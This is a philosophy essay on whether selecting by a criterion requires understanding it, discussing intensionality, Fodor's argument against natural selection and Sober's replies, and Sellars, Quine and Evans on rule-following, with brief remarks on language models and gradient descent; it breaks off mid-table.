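# Does selecting by a criterion require understanding it? Intensionality, counterfactuals and machine understanding

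## What does it mean to select by a criterion?

To select is to accept some things and reject others. A criterion is the property, or the rule about properties, by which the selector does this. A sieve selects grains by size, and a plant breeder may select flowers by the price they fetch. A frog snaps at some moving specks and ignores the rest, and a trained neural network marks some emails as spam and lets others through. Philosophers disagree about how much has to go on inside a selector for there to be a fact about what its criterion is, and in particular whether it has to represent the criterion or even understand it. The disagreement runs through the philosophy of language, mind and biology, and most of it arises because different properties often belong to the same things.

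### Red stones and round stones

Suppose a machine sorts stones from a conveyor belt in a quarry. So far it has accepted 500 stones, all red and round, and rejected 500, all green and square. The criterion "red" fits this record perfectly, and so do "round", "red and round", and "red or round" (where "or" allows for both).

| Rule | The 500 red round stones | The 500 green square stones | A green round stone | A red square stone |
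|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| Round | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Red and round | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Red or round | accept | reject | accept | accept |

The four rules agree on all 1,000 stones, and would agree on a million more of the same two kinds. They disagree only about kinds of stone that have not turned up. If the next stone is green and round and the machine accepts it, that rules out "red" and "red and round". A red square stone would then decide between "round" and "red or round".

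There are only four candidates because the stones in the example have only two features. A rule can accept or reject each of the two kinds of stone missing from the record, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rules. If stones can also be heavy or light, and all 1,000 were light, there are eight kinds of stone, six of them missing from the record, and 2⁶ = 64 rules that fit. With ten two-valued features, and still only two kinds of stone on record, the number of fitting rules has more than 300 digits.

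The extension of a property is the set of actual things that have it. Two properties are coextensive if the same actual things have both, either in a particular setting or everywhere. Red and round are coextensive on the quarry belt but not in the world at large, which contains green peas and rectangular red bricks. Having a heart and having a kidney are the textbook example of properties that are coextensive everywhere, assuming that every actual creature with one organ has the other. A separating case is a thing that has only one of two properties that usually occur together, such as a round green stone when the properties are red and round.

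### From sets to functions

A criterion is more than its extension, because "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but state different criteria. The usual way to capture the difference is with an intension, a function that gives a property's extension in each possible situation, not only the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* credits the idea to the logician Rudolf Carnap, whose example was "human" and "featherless biped". The same beings satisfy both in the actual world, but not in every possible one. John Perry's *Semantics, Possible-Worlds* gives the form that later became standard, in which a property is a function from possible worlds to extensions.

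Two situations are enough to show how this works for the stones. A is the set of 500 round stones and B the set of 500 square ones. In situation 1, the actual one, the A stones are red and the B stones are green. In situation 2, somebody repainted the stones before they reached the belt, so the A stones are green and the B stones are red.

| Property | Extension in situation 1 | Extension in situation 2 |
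|---|---|---|
| Red | A | B |
| Round | A | A |
| Red and round | A | the empty set |
| Red or round | A | A and B together |

Each row shows an intension for only two situations; the whole function would need a column for every possible situation. Two properties differ in intension if their rows differ in at least one column, and wherever the rows differ, something belongs to one set and not to the other. So two properties differ in intension exactly when some possible case separates them.

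A case that tests a criterion need only be possible. In *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (Carnap, 1955), two linguists are studying the speech of a German called Karl. One writes in his dictionary that "Pferd" means "horse", and the other writes "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, no animal that Karl will ever meet can show which of them is right. Carnap took W. V. Quine to hold that there is then no fact about which entry is right, and that the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Carnap proposed that the linguists describe a horse with a single horn in the middle of its forehead, or show Karl a picture of one, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd". A yes would support "horse or unicorn", and a no would support "horse". Carnap allowed every logically possible case, including those that the laws of nature exclude.

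That seems a good answer for Karl, but it doesn't apply to the quarry machine, which takes stones rather than descriptions of stones. An investigator can paint a stone and put it on the belt, or open the casing and find a light sensor behind a red filter, but can't question the machine.

### Triangular and trilateral

Even the complete table does not show every difference between criteria. A figure is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides. No closed, straight-sided figure in a plane can have one of these properties without the other, so the rows for "triangular" and "trilateral" match in every column. (The figure must be closed because three sticks laid end to end in a zigzag make three sides but only two corners.) A tester who wants to tell red from round can find or make a green round stone. But if she wants to tell triangular from trilateral, she could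 run every possible figure past the sorter and the verdicts would still fit both criteria equally well.

Yet the two seem different. One is about angles and the other about sides, and a child could learn to count sides without ever having thought about angles. Philosophers call a difference hyperintensional when it holds between properties or concepts that coincide in every possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) traces the word to a 1975 paper by Cresswell, who used it more narrowly, for positions in a sentence where swapping logical equivalents can change the truth value. There are also examples outside geometry. A 40% chance of getting a job is a 60% chance of not getting it, but people are readier to believe in a good outcome when they hear the first description. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), gives the example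 of "two" and "the only even prime", and thinks that somebody might have the first concept and lack the second.

Intensions are limited as a theory of what people think. If a proposition is only a function from worlds to truth values, there is just one necessary truth, because every necessary truth is true in all worlds. Perry points out that anyone who knows that 7 + 5 = 12 would then seem to know all of mathematics.

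Philosophers still disagree about whether hyperintensional differences belong to the world or only to ways of representing it. In a debate with Timothy Williamson in The Philosophers' Magazine (2026), Kit Fine distinguishes two easily confused doctrines, intensionalism about reality and intensionalism about language. The first holds that facts which necessarily obtain together are the same fact. The second is a further claim, and it seems possible to accept the first without it, for instance by saying that there is a single shape here and two concepts of it.

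Who wins this debate may not matter much for the question of selection. If there is a fact about whether a sorter goes by angles or by sides, correct verdicts cannot reveal it, so one has to look at how the sorter reaches them. A device that counts corners works differently from one that counts edges, and a smudge on the lens over one corner could fool the first without affecting the second. The smudged triangle still has three angles and three sides, so the difference in verdicts would come from the devices' mechanisms.

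### The Morning Star, and two words that sound alike

The same problem appears when people report what others know. "The morning star" and "the evening star" are both names for the planet Venus. In most sentences the names are interchangeable. If the morning star is visible near sunrise, so are Venus and the evening star. But George may know that the morning star is visible near sunrise without knowing that Venus is. Gottlob Frege, the German logician whose 1892 paper began the modern discussion, explained this by saying that the names present the same object in different ways, one as a body seen before sunrise and the other as a body seen after sunset.

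A context is intensional if swapping coextensive terms within it can turn a truth into a falsehood. "Knows that", "believes that" and "it is necessary that" create intensional contexts, and so does "selects for". The quarry machine accepted the red stones, and so the round stones, since they are the same stones. But "the machine selects for redness" can be true while "the machine selects for roundness" is false. Fodor's attack on the theory of natural selection in *Against Darwinism* rests on this point about "selects for".

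Intensionality, with an s, is a feature of sentences and of phrases in them. Intentionality, with a t, is the capacity of a state to be about something, as a belief about Venus is about Venus. Intending to do something is only one example of a state with intentionality. John Searle (1983), in *Intensional reports of Intentional states and speech acts*, argued that many people confuse the two when they notice that reports of beliefs are intensional and conclude that the beliefs themselves must be.

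The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives cases in which intentionality, or being about something, and intensionality each occur without the other. The novelist Romain Gary also wrote under the name Ajar, so a woman who saw Gary in the street saw Ajar, whether or not she knew it. Her seeing was about somebody, but the report of it stays true when one name replaces the other. Statements of natural law, by contrast, are intensional. It may be a law that all Ps are Q, and every Q may happen to be R, without its being a law that all Ps are R. Yet nobody thinks that a law of nature is about something in the way a belief is.

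A compass falls somewhere in between. It indicates where the North Pole is but not where the polar bears are, even if they all live there, because no law ties polar bears to the Pole. Reports of what a compass indicates are thus intensional to a degree. Fred Dretske, who developed the idea that such devices carry information, therefore credited them with some intentionality, but it is much weaker than a belief's. A thermometer that indicates temperature will also indicate air pressure wherever a law links the two, whereas a person can have a belief about one and none about the other. So the mere fact that "selects for" is intensional gives no reason to think that whatever selects for redness has thoughts about red.

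### What the question asks

People suspect that selecting by a criterion requires understanding it because of the following argument. A selector whose criterion is redness, not roundness, has to classify green round stones correctly, including those it never encounters. So it has to identify counterfactual cases. It can do that only if it represents its criterion intensionally, because the extension alone doesn't distinguish red from round. And to represent a criterion intensionally is to understand it. Each step is plausible on some reading, but it is much less clear that any single reading makes them all plausible.

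"Identifying counterfactual cases" might mean responding correctly when such a case turns up. The machine with the red filter does at least this, since its gate would have stayed shut if a green round stone had come down the belt. On the usual account, simplified a little, this counterfactual is true if, among the possible situations in which such a stone comes, the gate stays shut in those most like the actual one. The machine doesn't need to consider the counterfactual for it to be true of the machine. The same holds for kangaroos in the standard example from the literature, that they would topple over if they had no tails.

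To "select by a criterion" might also mean to judge a case that somebody only describes or supposes, as Karl does with the unicorn. This is a different ability, since a sensor can fully satisfy the first sense of the phrase without being able to do this at all.

Language models make the line harder to draw. Carnap remarked that the concept of intension applies even to a robot, and in *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen replaces the robot with a language model. The model receives a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, and outputs whether the individual falls under the concept. But the description is itself an input that has turned up, so judging a supposed stone might be one more case of responding correctly to an input, in this case a sentence instead of a stone. Allen accepts that the method is only as good as the grounds for trusting that the model captures the concept's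 meaning, which is widely debated.

"Representing a criterion intensionally" is even more ambiguous. It has three senses. In the weakest, a true description of the selector contains an intensional phrase, such as "selects for redness and not for roundness", but nothing inside the machine needs to stand for red. A stronger sense requires an internal state whose content determines which things are the right ones in every situation, including after repainting. Such a state can be wrong about a stone, and it guides what the system does with that stone. The strongest sense requires the selector to represent the criterion under one description and not another, as George thinks of the planet as the morning star and not as Venus. Fodor marks this with the words "as such". If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, thinking about Granny's favourite animals does not show that someone has the concept of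 a dog, because he may not be thinking of them as dogs. A state that presents its object under a description can distinguish triangular from trilateral, which a state whose content is only a function from situations to sets cannot do.

As a working definition, to understand a criterion is to know what condition a thing has to meet, and to be able to use that knowledge for more than sorting, such as explaining a verdict or noticing a mistaken one. The first part, knowing the condition, is close to what Carnap meant by understanding a word. He also allowed that understanding comes in degrees. In his example, a speaker named Karl may be unable to say whether "Mensch" (human being) applies to a creature halfway between man and dog, because he has never needed to decide. Carnap comments that Karl does not completely understand the word.

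If identifying a case means only responding to it, and representing intensionally means only fitting an intensional description, then selecting by a criterion does not require understanding it. A sensor behind a red filter does both, and nobody supposes that it understands redness. If the terms instead mean judging hypothetical cases and representing the criterion under a description, the last step of the argument is fairly short, because an agent that can do both is most of the way to understanding. But the argument works only if every selector must do these things, and the sensor looks like a counterexample.

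Fodor doubts that there is any fact about which of two coextensive properties a process selects for when no mind guides the selection. Others accept that there is such a fact but disagree about what it would take for a state inside the selector to represent that property.

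## Can a mindless process select for one of two properties that always occur together?

Fodor set out to criticise evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the human mind as products of natural selection, but along the way he decided that the problem lay with natural selection itself. He made the case in 2008 and again in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), which he wrote with Piattelli-Palmarini, a fellow cognitive scientist. Both works dispute the claim that natural selection explains why creatures have the traits they have, without questioning that evolution happens or that species share ancestors.

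Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Suppose that only some animals in an ancient population had hearts, and that some generations later every animal had one. There was then selection of both pumping and thumping, because "selection of" covers every property the selected animals had. Most biologists would add that there was selection for pumping only, and that thumping was a free-rider, a trait that spread because it came along with a useful one. Fodor asked what could make this second claim true, given that exactly the same animals pumped and thumped.

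### Only a mind or a law

The argument in *Against Darwinism* has five premises:

1. To explain why creatures have their traits, the theory of natural selection needs the notion of selection for a trait, and "selects for" is intensional.
2. When two traits are coextensive, the difference between selection for one and selection for the other depends on counterfactuals about what would happen if the traits came apart.
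3. Only two things could make these counterfactuals true: the intentions of an agent that does the selecting, or laws about which traits win against which.
4. Natural selection is not an agent and has no intentions.
5. There are no laws about which traits win against which.

If all this is right, the theory can't explain how traits come to be distributed among living things.

To show what intentions would add, Fodor imagines his granny breeding zinnias to sell on market day. The zinnias that fetch the best prices happen to have the most elaborate roots, so whenever she keeps a valuable plant, she keeps one with elaborate roots. But she selects for price, because price is what she has in mind. If the plants that sold had short roots, or green roots with yellow polka dots, she would keep those. She needn't know anything about roots, or be clever or conscious. Fodor allows that she might be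 a robot, provided that she selects with a goal in mind.

Granny's intention may determine less than Fodor suggests. She can't tell a plant's price by looking at it, so she has to go by something else, such as petal size. If buyers came to prefer small petals and nobody told her, she would go on keeping the plants with large petals, because her choice in that situation depends on the cue she uses. Her intention explains why keeping those plants would now be a mistake, and why she would stop once she found out.

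In natural selection, nobody has the intention. Writers about evolution often speak of Mother Nature, or of what selfish genes want, and if such agents existed, they could select frogs intentionally, as Granny selects zinnias. But they are fictions, and Fodor points out that something that doesn't exist can't cause anything.

Laws could distinguish the two properties as well as intentions could, because a law holds in possible situations as well as actual ones. If it were a law that creatures with one trait outcompete creatures with another, it would also cover situations in which the winning trait occurred without the property that usually accompanies it. Fodor thinks it very unlikely that there are any such laws. Being green helps an animal on a green background, unless the camouflage also hides it from mates. Being big helps against some predators but makes it harder to run from others.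 He accepts that most laws outside physics hold only when other things are equal, but in those cases other factors obscure an underlying tendency. Big and small animals are both common, and he can find no underlying tendency for either to do better than the other.

Fodor compares the search for laws of selection with the search for a theory of getting rich. Genghis Khan, Andrew Carnegie and Carnegie's heirs each got rich in a different way. Each case has an explanation, but nobody expects one law to cover them all. In his view, evolutionary explanations are also historical narratives, like the story that Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for cavalry, and he holds that narratives don't support counterfactuals. Small mammals outlasted the dinosaurs, perhaps because small animals can steal eggs, or perhaps because those mammals could tolerate a change of climate. Fodor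 can tell a plausible story in which they would have won without the meteor, and another in which they would not. He concludes that there is very likely no such thing as "selection for".

### Whisky, ice and hearts

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replied that Fodor had skipped over what "selection for" means. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if the organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the cause.

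This explains why "selects for" is intensional without appealing to a mind. "The animal survived because its heart pumped" can be true while "the animal survived because its heart thumped" is false, even if every heart that pumps also thumps and vice versa. Claims about which property caused an effect are always intensional, in chemistry as well as in biology. So anyone who denies that there are facts about selection for must also deny that any trait ever caused better survival. Biologists think they have excellent evidence of selection for DDT resistance in agricultural pests and for dark colour in moths. Sober argues that because the denial conflicts with such evidence, one of Fodor's premises must be false.

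Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, argues that selection for a property is a causal relation like any other, so experiments can test which of two co-occurring properties is responsible. He uses an example from his opponents, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini. If whisky on the rocks makes you tipsy and you wonder whether the whisky or the ice is responsible, you can drink the whisky neat and then try iced water. They regard this as elementary but think that selection for a property raises a special problem, which Sober denies. An experimenter can muffle a heart and let it pump, or stop it from pumping and keep the noise going, and see how the animals fare. When two genes always occur together in the wild, a laboratory can knock out either one, or both, and compare the results with unaltered animals.

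Fodor's side emphasizes that the experimenters have minds. They do, but pumping was already the cause of the animal's survival before an experimenter muffled its heart, and it would have been the cause if no experimenter had ever lived.

Sober also thinks that there are laws of selection, although biologists call them models. His main example is R. A. Fisher's explanation of sex ratios. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if a generation of *m* males and *f* females produces *N* young, the average male has *N/m* young and the average female has *N/f*. Suppose 300 males and 100 females produce 600 young. The average male then has two and the average female has six. A parent who contributed four daughters to that generation can expect 24 grandchildren, and a parent who contributed four sons can expect eight. So if males outnumber females, mating is random, and sons and daughters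 take equal resources to rear, there will be selection for producing daughters. The reasoning is not specific to any species, and it applies even to populations that never existed.

Sober thinks that this claim, stated carefully, is a mathematical truth, which creates a dilemma for Fodor. If mathematical truths can count as laws, there are laws of selection, contrary to the fifth premise. If laws have to be empirical, something other than a law supports the counterfactuals, and Fodor was wrong to say that only minds and laws could.

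Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that such models aren't causal explanations at all. Alex Rosenberg, another philosopher of biology, partly agrees with them, saying that the models support no causal counterfactuals. That seems too strong. We can work out from geometry alone that if a square field had been twice as wide, it would have had four times the area, and we can work out from Fisher's model in the same way what would follow if males outnumbered females. Causal facts make a population fit the model, but once it fits, the consequences are certain.

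The model has a different limitation that matters more here. Suppose the parents who produce daughters are also the only ones with spots. Fisher's reasoning shows that producing daughters brings an advantage, but it doesn't cover spots, so it can't show that they bring none. Ruling out selection for spots requires finding out what they do, by experiment or by studying the animals. A general law can therefore establish that there is selection for one property without establishing that there is none for the other.

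### The sieve in the footnote

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor offers to bet "moderate sums" that minds and laws are the only candidates, but he adds a note that discusses a possible third. The note describes a batch of pebbles in which the round ones are all red and the square ones are all some other colour. Someone runs the batch through a filter with round holes, and only red pebbles come out. Yet the filter seems to sort by shape and not by colour. Fodor agrees, because the filter works in such a way that a green round pebble would have gone through as well. He considers calling this a very local law about this kind of machine, but finds the idea forced. He says that the structure of the mechanism grounds the counterfactual.

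This is a large concession, because it means there is a fact about which of two coextensive properties the filter selects for, even though the filter has no intentions and, by Fodor's own account, no law of selection underlies it.

He might answer that the structure of a filter grounds counterfactuals only together with the laws of mechanics, so the counterfactuals still depend on laws. That would save the premise that only minds or laws can ground them, but he would have to give up the premise that there are no suitable laws, since the laws of mechanics and chemistry hold in forests as well as in workshops. If only laws of selection count as suitable, then the filter is a counterexample to the first premise. Either way, the argument no longer shows that there are no facts about what natural selection selects for.

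Sober asks why there shouldn't be mechanisms in nature that do what the filter does. An author's draft of *Against Darwinism* answers that competition is central to natural selection but plays no part in a filter, which would treat a single marble just as it treats a thousand. The difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should matter here. Whether a hare escapes a fox may depend on how fast the other hares are, but its leg muscles still make a difference to its escape and the shape of its spleen does not, even if all the fast hares have oddly shaped spleens.

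Fodor ends the published note, as Sober quotes it, by arguing that if the filter is typical, what grounds selection varies as much as the mechanisms that do the selecting, so there can be no theory of selection as such. This may well be his best point, but it is about whether a general theory is possible. It assumes that in each case there is a fact about which property was selected for.

The filter in the note differs slightly from the one Sober described. His 1984 passage, which the blog Hodges' Model (2017) reproduces in part, describes a toy that belonged to his young son. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom. The biggest balls are red, the middling ones yellow and the smallest green. When someone shakes the toy, the red balls stay at the top and the green ones fall to the bottom. The coextensive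 properties are therefore size and colour, where Fodor has shape and colour, and in Sober's toy the red objects are the ones that don't get through.

The change introduces a mistake. A square pebble will fall through a round hole if it is small enough, and a round pebble will stick if it is too big. Fodor's filter responds to whether a pebble fits the hole, so it separates round from square only in a batch where the round ones fit and the square ones are too wide. If a mechanism's structure determines what it selects for, this one does not select for roundness. Sober's version avoids the problem because its holes do sort by size. Even with a device as simple as a filter, the criterion that seems obvious to an observer may not be the one the device uses.

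*What Darwin Got Wrong* raises a different objection to the toy, which is that whether a sieve selects for smallness or for bigness depends on what its user has in mind. A cook who sieves flour wants the small particles, while a prospector who pans for gold wants the large ones. Sober replies that he never thought otherwise. He had stipulated that reaching the bottom counted as success, and he could have stipulated the top. Either way, the balls end up where they do because of their size, and their colour plays no part. In natural selection, he adds, nobody has to stipulate what counts as success, since it is survival and reproduction.

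Sober separates two questions that the phrase "what it selects for" combines. The first is which property makes the difference to where a thing ends up, and the toy's structure settles that. The second is which place counts as being selected, and the toy leaves that open. The book also says that the toy could equally be described as sorting by colour, but Sober points out that only a page earlier the book says the toy's effect on the balls is independent of their colour.

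### A fact that the theory can't explain

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that when two traits always occur together, there is a fact about which one causes fitness, and that scientists can often discover it by experiment or by taking a system apart. They argue that the theory of natural selection can't explain what distinguishes the trait that causes fitness from the trait that merely comes with it. By the time of the paperback, they felt that almost everyone had misread them. In a letter to the Times Literary Supplement, reproduced on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True (2010), they called a review by the philosopher Samir Okasha "a really egregious misreading". Their critics took them to deny that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness, a view they write that they "wouldn't be caught dead" holding.

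The critics had some excuse, because the 2008 paper had concluded that selection for a trait very likely doesn't exist. The two positions are consistent only if a trait can cause fitness without being selected for, so the authors have to reject Sober's definition.

They argue that the definition makes the theory empty. According to the theory, creatures have a trait because there was selection for it. If "there was selection for it" just means that the trait caused reproductive success, they argue, the theory amounts to the claim that a trait causes reproductive success because it causes reproductive success. They compare this with explaining why John is an unmarried man by saying that he is a bachelor.

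But this changes what the theory is supposed to explain, which is why creatures have the trait now. Hearts are common today because they pumped blood, and animals with pumping hearts therefore left more descendants who inherited such hearts. This explanation isn't circular. Similarly, John's being a bachelor doesn't explain his being unmarried, but it may explain why he has never had a mother-in-law. The authors are right that, on Sober's definition, nobody can explain selection for pumping by saying that pumping caused fitness, since these are the same fact. Sober accepts this, and denies that any mechanism is needed to connect the two.

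Another argument in the paperback replies seems to be the authors' real reason for their view. A scientist can run experiments, look inside a mechanism or ask the person who built it. Natural selection, they say, can do none of these things and can only recognise correlations between traits and fitness. If two traits always occur together, both correlate with fitness to the same degree.

Natural selection can't run experiments or recognise correlations, but it doesn't need to do either to favour a useful trait. The argument mistakenly treats it as an investigator that must first work out which trait is useful. Animals whose hearts pump stay alive because their blood circulates, whether or not anything identifies pumping as the useful trait. Similarly, the alcohol in whisky with ice makes people drunk without anyone having to rule out the ice as the cause.

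The argument is partly right, however. As long as pumping and thumping occur together, they spread at exactly the same rate, and they would have done so if thumping had been the useful one. The two stories differ in how the animals survived, but the record of which animals survived fits both, just as the quarry machine's record fit four rules.

### What do all cases of selection have in common?

The linguist Norbert Hornstein (2010), in *An Outline of the Fodor & Piattelli-Palmarini Argument against Natural Selection*, gives a more charitable reconstruction that is in some ways harder to answer. He grants that biologists can and routinely do give causal accounts of particular cases of evolution. But on his reconstruction, the mechanisms in these accounts have nothing in common except that some creatures win and others lose. A general causal theory would need counterfactual-supporting laws,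 and natural selection contains none. Biologists might add laws from elsewhere, for instance about how development constrains bodies, but then the explanation would come from the added laws. Hornstein says that crediting natural selection with the result would be like crediting Newton's theory with explaining electromagnetism because one can add Maxwell's equations to it.

On this reading, there are facts about what is selected for, but biology has no general theory of them. The paperback similarly readily accepts that polar bears are white partly because white bears were harder to see in the snow, and it calls this explanation natural history.

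Sober had already conceded part of this. He agrees that we can say little of substance about what all cases of *selection for* have in common, but he doesn't think a theory needs a general account of this. Physics has separate laws for gravitational and electrical force, and both obey *F = ma*. Evolutionary theory likewise has many source laws, which describe the circumstances that produce selection for particular traits, and a shared body of consequence laws, which describe what happens to a population once there are differences in fitness.

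One of his examples of a consequence law concerns altruism. Individuals interact in pairs, and an altruist bears a cost *c* to give its partner a benefit *b*. Let *r* be the probability that an altruist's partner is an altruist, minus the probability that a selfish individual's partner is one. On average, an altruist gains *br* more from its partners than a selfish individual does, but loses *c* by helping. So altruism will tend to spread if *br > c*, or equivalently *r > c/b*. If helping has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4, *r* has to be more than a quarter. This condition is the same whether the help is food or warning calls. Since cases with very different mechanisms fall under one generalisation, it seems wrong to say that all they have in common is that some individuals win and others lose.

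It is also a generalisation about selection *of* altruism, because it specifies only how fit each type is, not which property makes it fit. Sober takes this to show that the theory can explain some distributions of traits without the notion of selection *for*, contrary to Fodor's first premise.

The two sides also argue over complexity. Sober says that the gravitational force on the earth depends on the sun, the moon and all the stars, yet nobody concludes that there are no laws of gravity. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that the law of gravity involves only masses and distances. A universal law of fitness would have to cover every kind of creature and environment, and more than ten thousand species are said to share Central Park alone. This is a fair reply to the comparison with gravity, but it has less force against models like Fisher's, which are not meant to cover every creature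 and trait.

### Rosenberg turns the argument round

Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, thinks that Fodor discovered something important but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Fodor had argued in earlier work that natural selection can't give a mental state one definite content, such as "fly" rather than "fly or small dark dot". Because he was sure that thoughts have definite contents, he rejected evolutionary theories of content and eventually Darwin's theory too. Rosenberg agrees that natural selection can't produce definite contents, but he holds that it is the only process that could have built minds, and so he concludes that thoughts don't have definite contents.

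Rosenberg's defence of Darwin starts from the claim that nature contains no selection for, only selection against. The environment is a passive filter that removes what falls below some threshold and lets everything else through, including neutral traits. Since many traits are neutral, a trait that isn't selected against isn't necessarily selected for. If a harmful gene sits next to a useful one on a chromosome, the two will spread together until the chromosome happens to break between them, and only then can the harmful gene disappear without the useful one.

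This probably does not solve Fodor's puzzle, since "selects against" is as intensional as "selects for". Haemoglobin carries oxygen and is red. If animals whose blood was neither red nor good at carrying oxygen died out, we can still ask whether there was selection against the poor oxygen supply or against the lack of red. Rosenberg has a good answer, which is that a molecule would have been selected against if it carried oxygen badly, but not if it merely failed to be red. This follows from the physics and chemistry of respiration under the conditions on Earth, with no law of selection involved. But then the chemistry alone distinguishes the two properties, as the structure of the filter did in Fodor's note, and it would equally support the claim that there was selection for oxygen transport.

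Rosenberg says that the two properties always occur together in the respiratory systems of animals, which is not quite right. Horseshoe crabs carry oxygen with a copper compound, and their blood is blue. They are an actual case of one property occurring without the other, and they support the chemistry.

His conclusion about thought doesn't follow from any of this. If chemistry can favour oxygen over redness, natural selection is more sensitive to the difference between properties that always occur together than Fodor and Rosenberg both suppose. Such facts may still be too coarse to give a frog's internal state a definite content, but showing that would take a separate argument about what content requires.

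### Selectors with nothing in mind

If Sober is right about causes, as Fodor's own note suggests, then a process that represents nothing can select for one of two properties that always occur together. It would be enough for one property to affect the outcome and the other not to. No small green pebble has ever reached the filter, and nothing in the filter represents size, but such a pebble would fall through. The same reasoning should apply to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, because it is as mindless as the filter.

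The answer does not apply to every pair of properties. Painting a round red object another color separates red from round. A heart's pumping and thumping occur together because of how hearts work, so separating them requires interfering with the heart. But nothing can separate triangular from trilateral, so only the steps inside a device could determine which of those it selects by, and a simple filter has too few steps for the question to arise.

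In *Granny versus mother nature* (1996), Daniel Dennett replied to an earlier version of Fodor's complaint. He argued that natural selection's lack of representation is no objection to Darwin, because the beauty of the theory is that it shows how meaning can arise by small steps from what has none. That may be so, but the steps have to lead to something that the filter lacks. Fodor observes that intentions can fail, and asks whether Mother Nature ever tries to select for one thing and gets another. Granny can fail, for example by keeping the large-petalled plants after the fashion has changed and then not selling them. If a hole in a filter wears too wide, bigger pebbles fall through it, and that is how the filter now works. The change is a fault only to somebody who wanted small pebbles.

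## Can a system follow a rule without representing it?

A rule here is an instruction that covers many cases, such as "accept red stones". Granny has her criterion in mind, but following a rule can't always involve consulting it, because then nobody could follow any rule at all. So having a rule in mind and consulting it can't always be what separates following the rule from merely behaving regularly.

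### Cards that explain cards

Suppose the quarry replaces its machine with a worker, and the foreman gives her a card with the rule "Accept red stones". She can't use it unless she knows which stones count as red, so the foreman adds a second card that defines red stones as those that match a painted chip. Now she has to know what counts as matching, since a green stone may match the chip in size and shine. A third card could define matching, but she would have to know how to apply that card too. If applying a rule always required consulting a further rule, she could never start sorting.

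Wilfrid Sellars raised the problem for language in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954). If children learned their first language by learning to obey its rules, they would already need a language in which to understand those rules, and they would have to learn that language's rules first. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) has a version for logic. The Tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a third premise, that the conclusion follows from the first two. The Tortoise then asks for a fourth premise saying that the conclusion follows from the first three, and so on without end.

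The regress shows that people sometimes apply a rule without consulting one. This is compatible with their consulting rules at other times, as the worker does when she reads her card. A computer likewise stores its program as a list of instructions, and the processor's circuits carry them out without another list that explains how. So a represented rule can guide behaviour only in a system that also does some things without consulting any rule.

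### The bee's dance

The view at the other extreme, that following a rule is just behaving as the rule requires, seems too weak. Someone who wanders across a chequered floor may happen to move like a knight for a few steps, but she isn't following the rules of chess.

Sellars looked for something in between, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. In a 1974 definition quoted in the blog post *Sellars on Following a Rule*, this is behaviour that exhibits a pattern because the tendency to produce the pattern has been selectively reinforced and the tendency to depart from it extinguished. Whoever behaves this way need not intend the pattern. His 1954 paper uses the example of the dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to flowers. The bee does not plan the dance or aim at its pattern. Yet each turn and wiggle occurs because of the pattern it belongs to, since bees inherited the tendency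 to dance this way from ancestors whose dances led others to food.

Adults who already know the rules can reinforce children's correct responses. A toddler can learn to say "red" at the right times because his parents praise him when he does, and he needs no rule to benefit from the praise.

This stops the regress, but it leaves open whether the toddler has picked up his parents' rule or a different one. If all his red toys are balls, his parents may praise him because of the colour, while his habit comes to depend on the shape.

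### Fitting and guiding

W. V. Quine thought it often makes no clear sense to ask which of two equivalent rules somebody follows. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two English grammars that generate the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and boys at another learn it from a streamlined modern one. All the boys end up sounding alike, so both grammars *fit* their speech, meaning that both describe it truly. But each grammar *guides* only the boys who learned it, because guiding is a matter of cause and effect. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but Quine holds that neither guides them, because a rule guides someone only if that person knows the rule and can state it.

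The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that there is something between the two. In their view, native speakers have one particular grammar implicitly in mind, so a grammar that generates all the right sentences can still be the wrong one. *Knowledge of Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes a description of the "Received View" that knowing a language means having an explicit internal representation of its rules.

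Quine asks what evidence could support this. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is correct would not help, because we don't understand the question ourselves until we have a test for the "real" parts of a sentence. Their judgments about whether sentences are grammatical can't decide it either, because both grammars predict the same judgments. Quine allows that other dispositions might help, such as which transformations of a sentence speakers will accept, and that such an inquiry could eventually convince him. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King says the general consensus is that Chomsky answered these criticisms adequately, but disagrees with it.

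Quine's notion of guidance combines being able to state a rule with having that rule cause what one says, and a speaker can have one without the other. A Danish boy who learned the old grammar may still be able to recite it at forty, long after he began speaking by ear, though its rules no longer cause anything he says. Native speakers' sentences also have causes, whether or not the speakers can state them. If guidance is causal, we should ask how the causes of their speech are organised rather than what they can recite.

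### Ten wires or one peg

Gareth Evans proposed this in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), and Martin Davies developed it in 1987. In one example, two machines each have ten keys, marked 0 to 9, and pressing a key lights up the number seven higher, so the rule "add seven" fits both machines exactly. In the first machine, ten wires each connect a key to a lamp. In the second, a wheel starts at the pressed number and turns forward seven notches, a distance set by a peg.

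| | Ten wires | One peg |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 3 gives 10, 4 gives 11 | 3 gives 10, 4 gives 11 |
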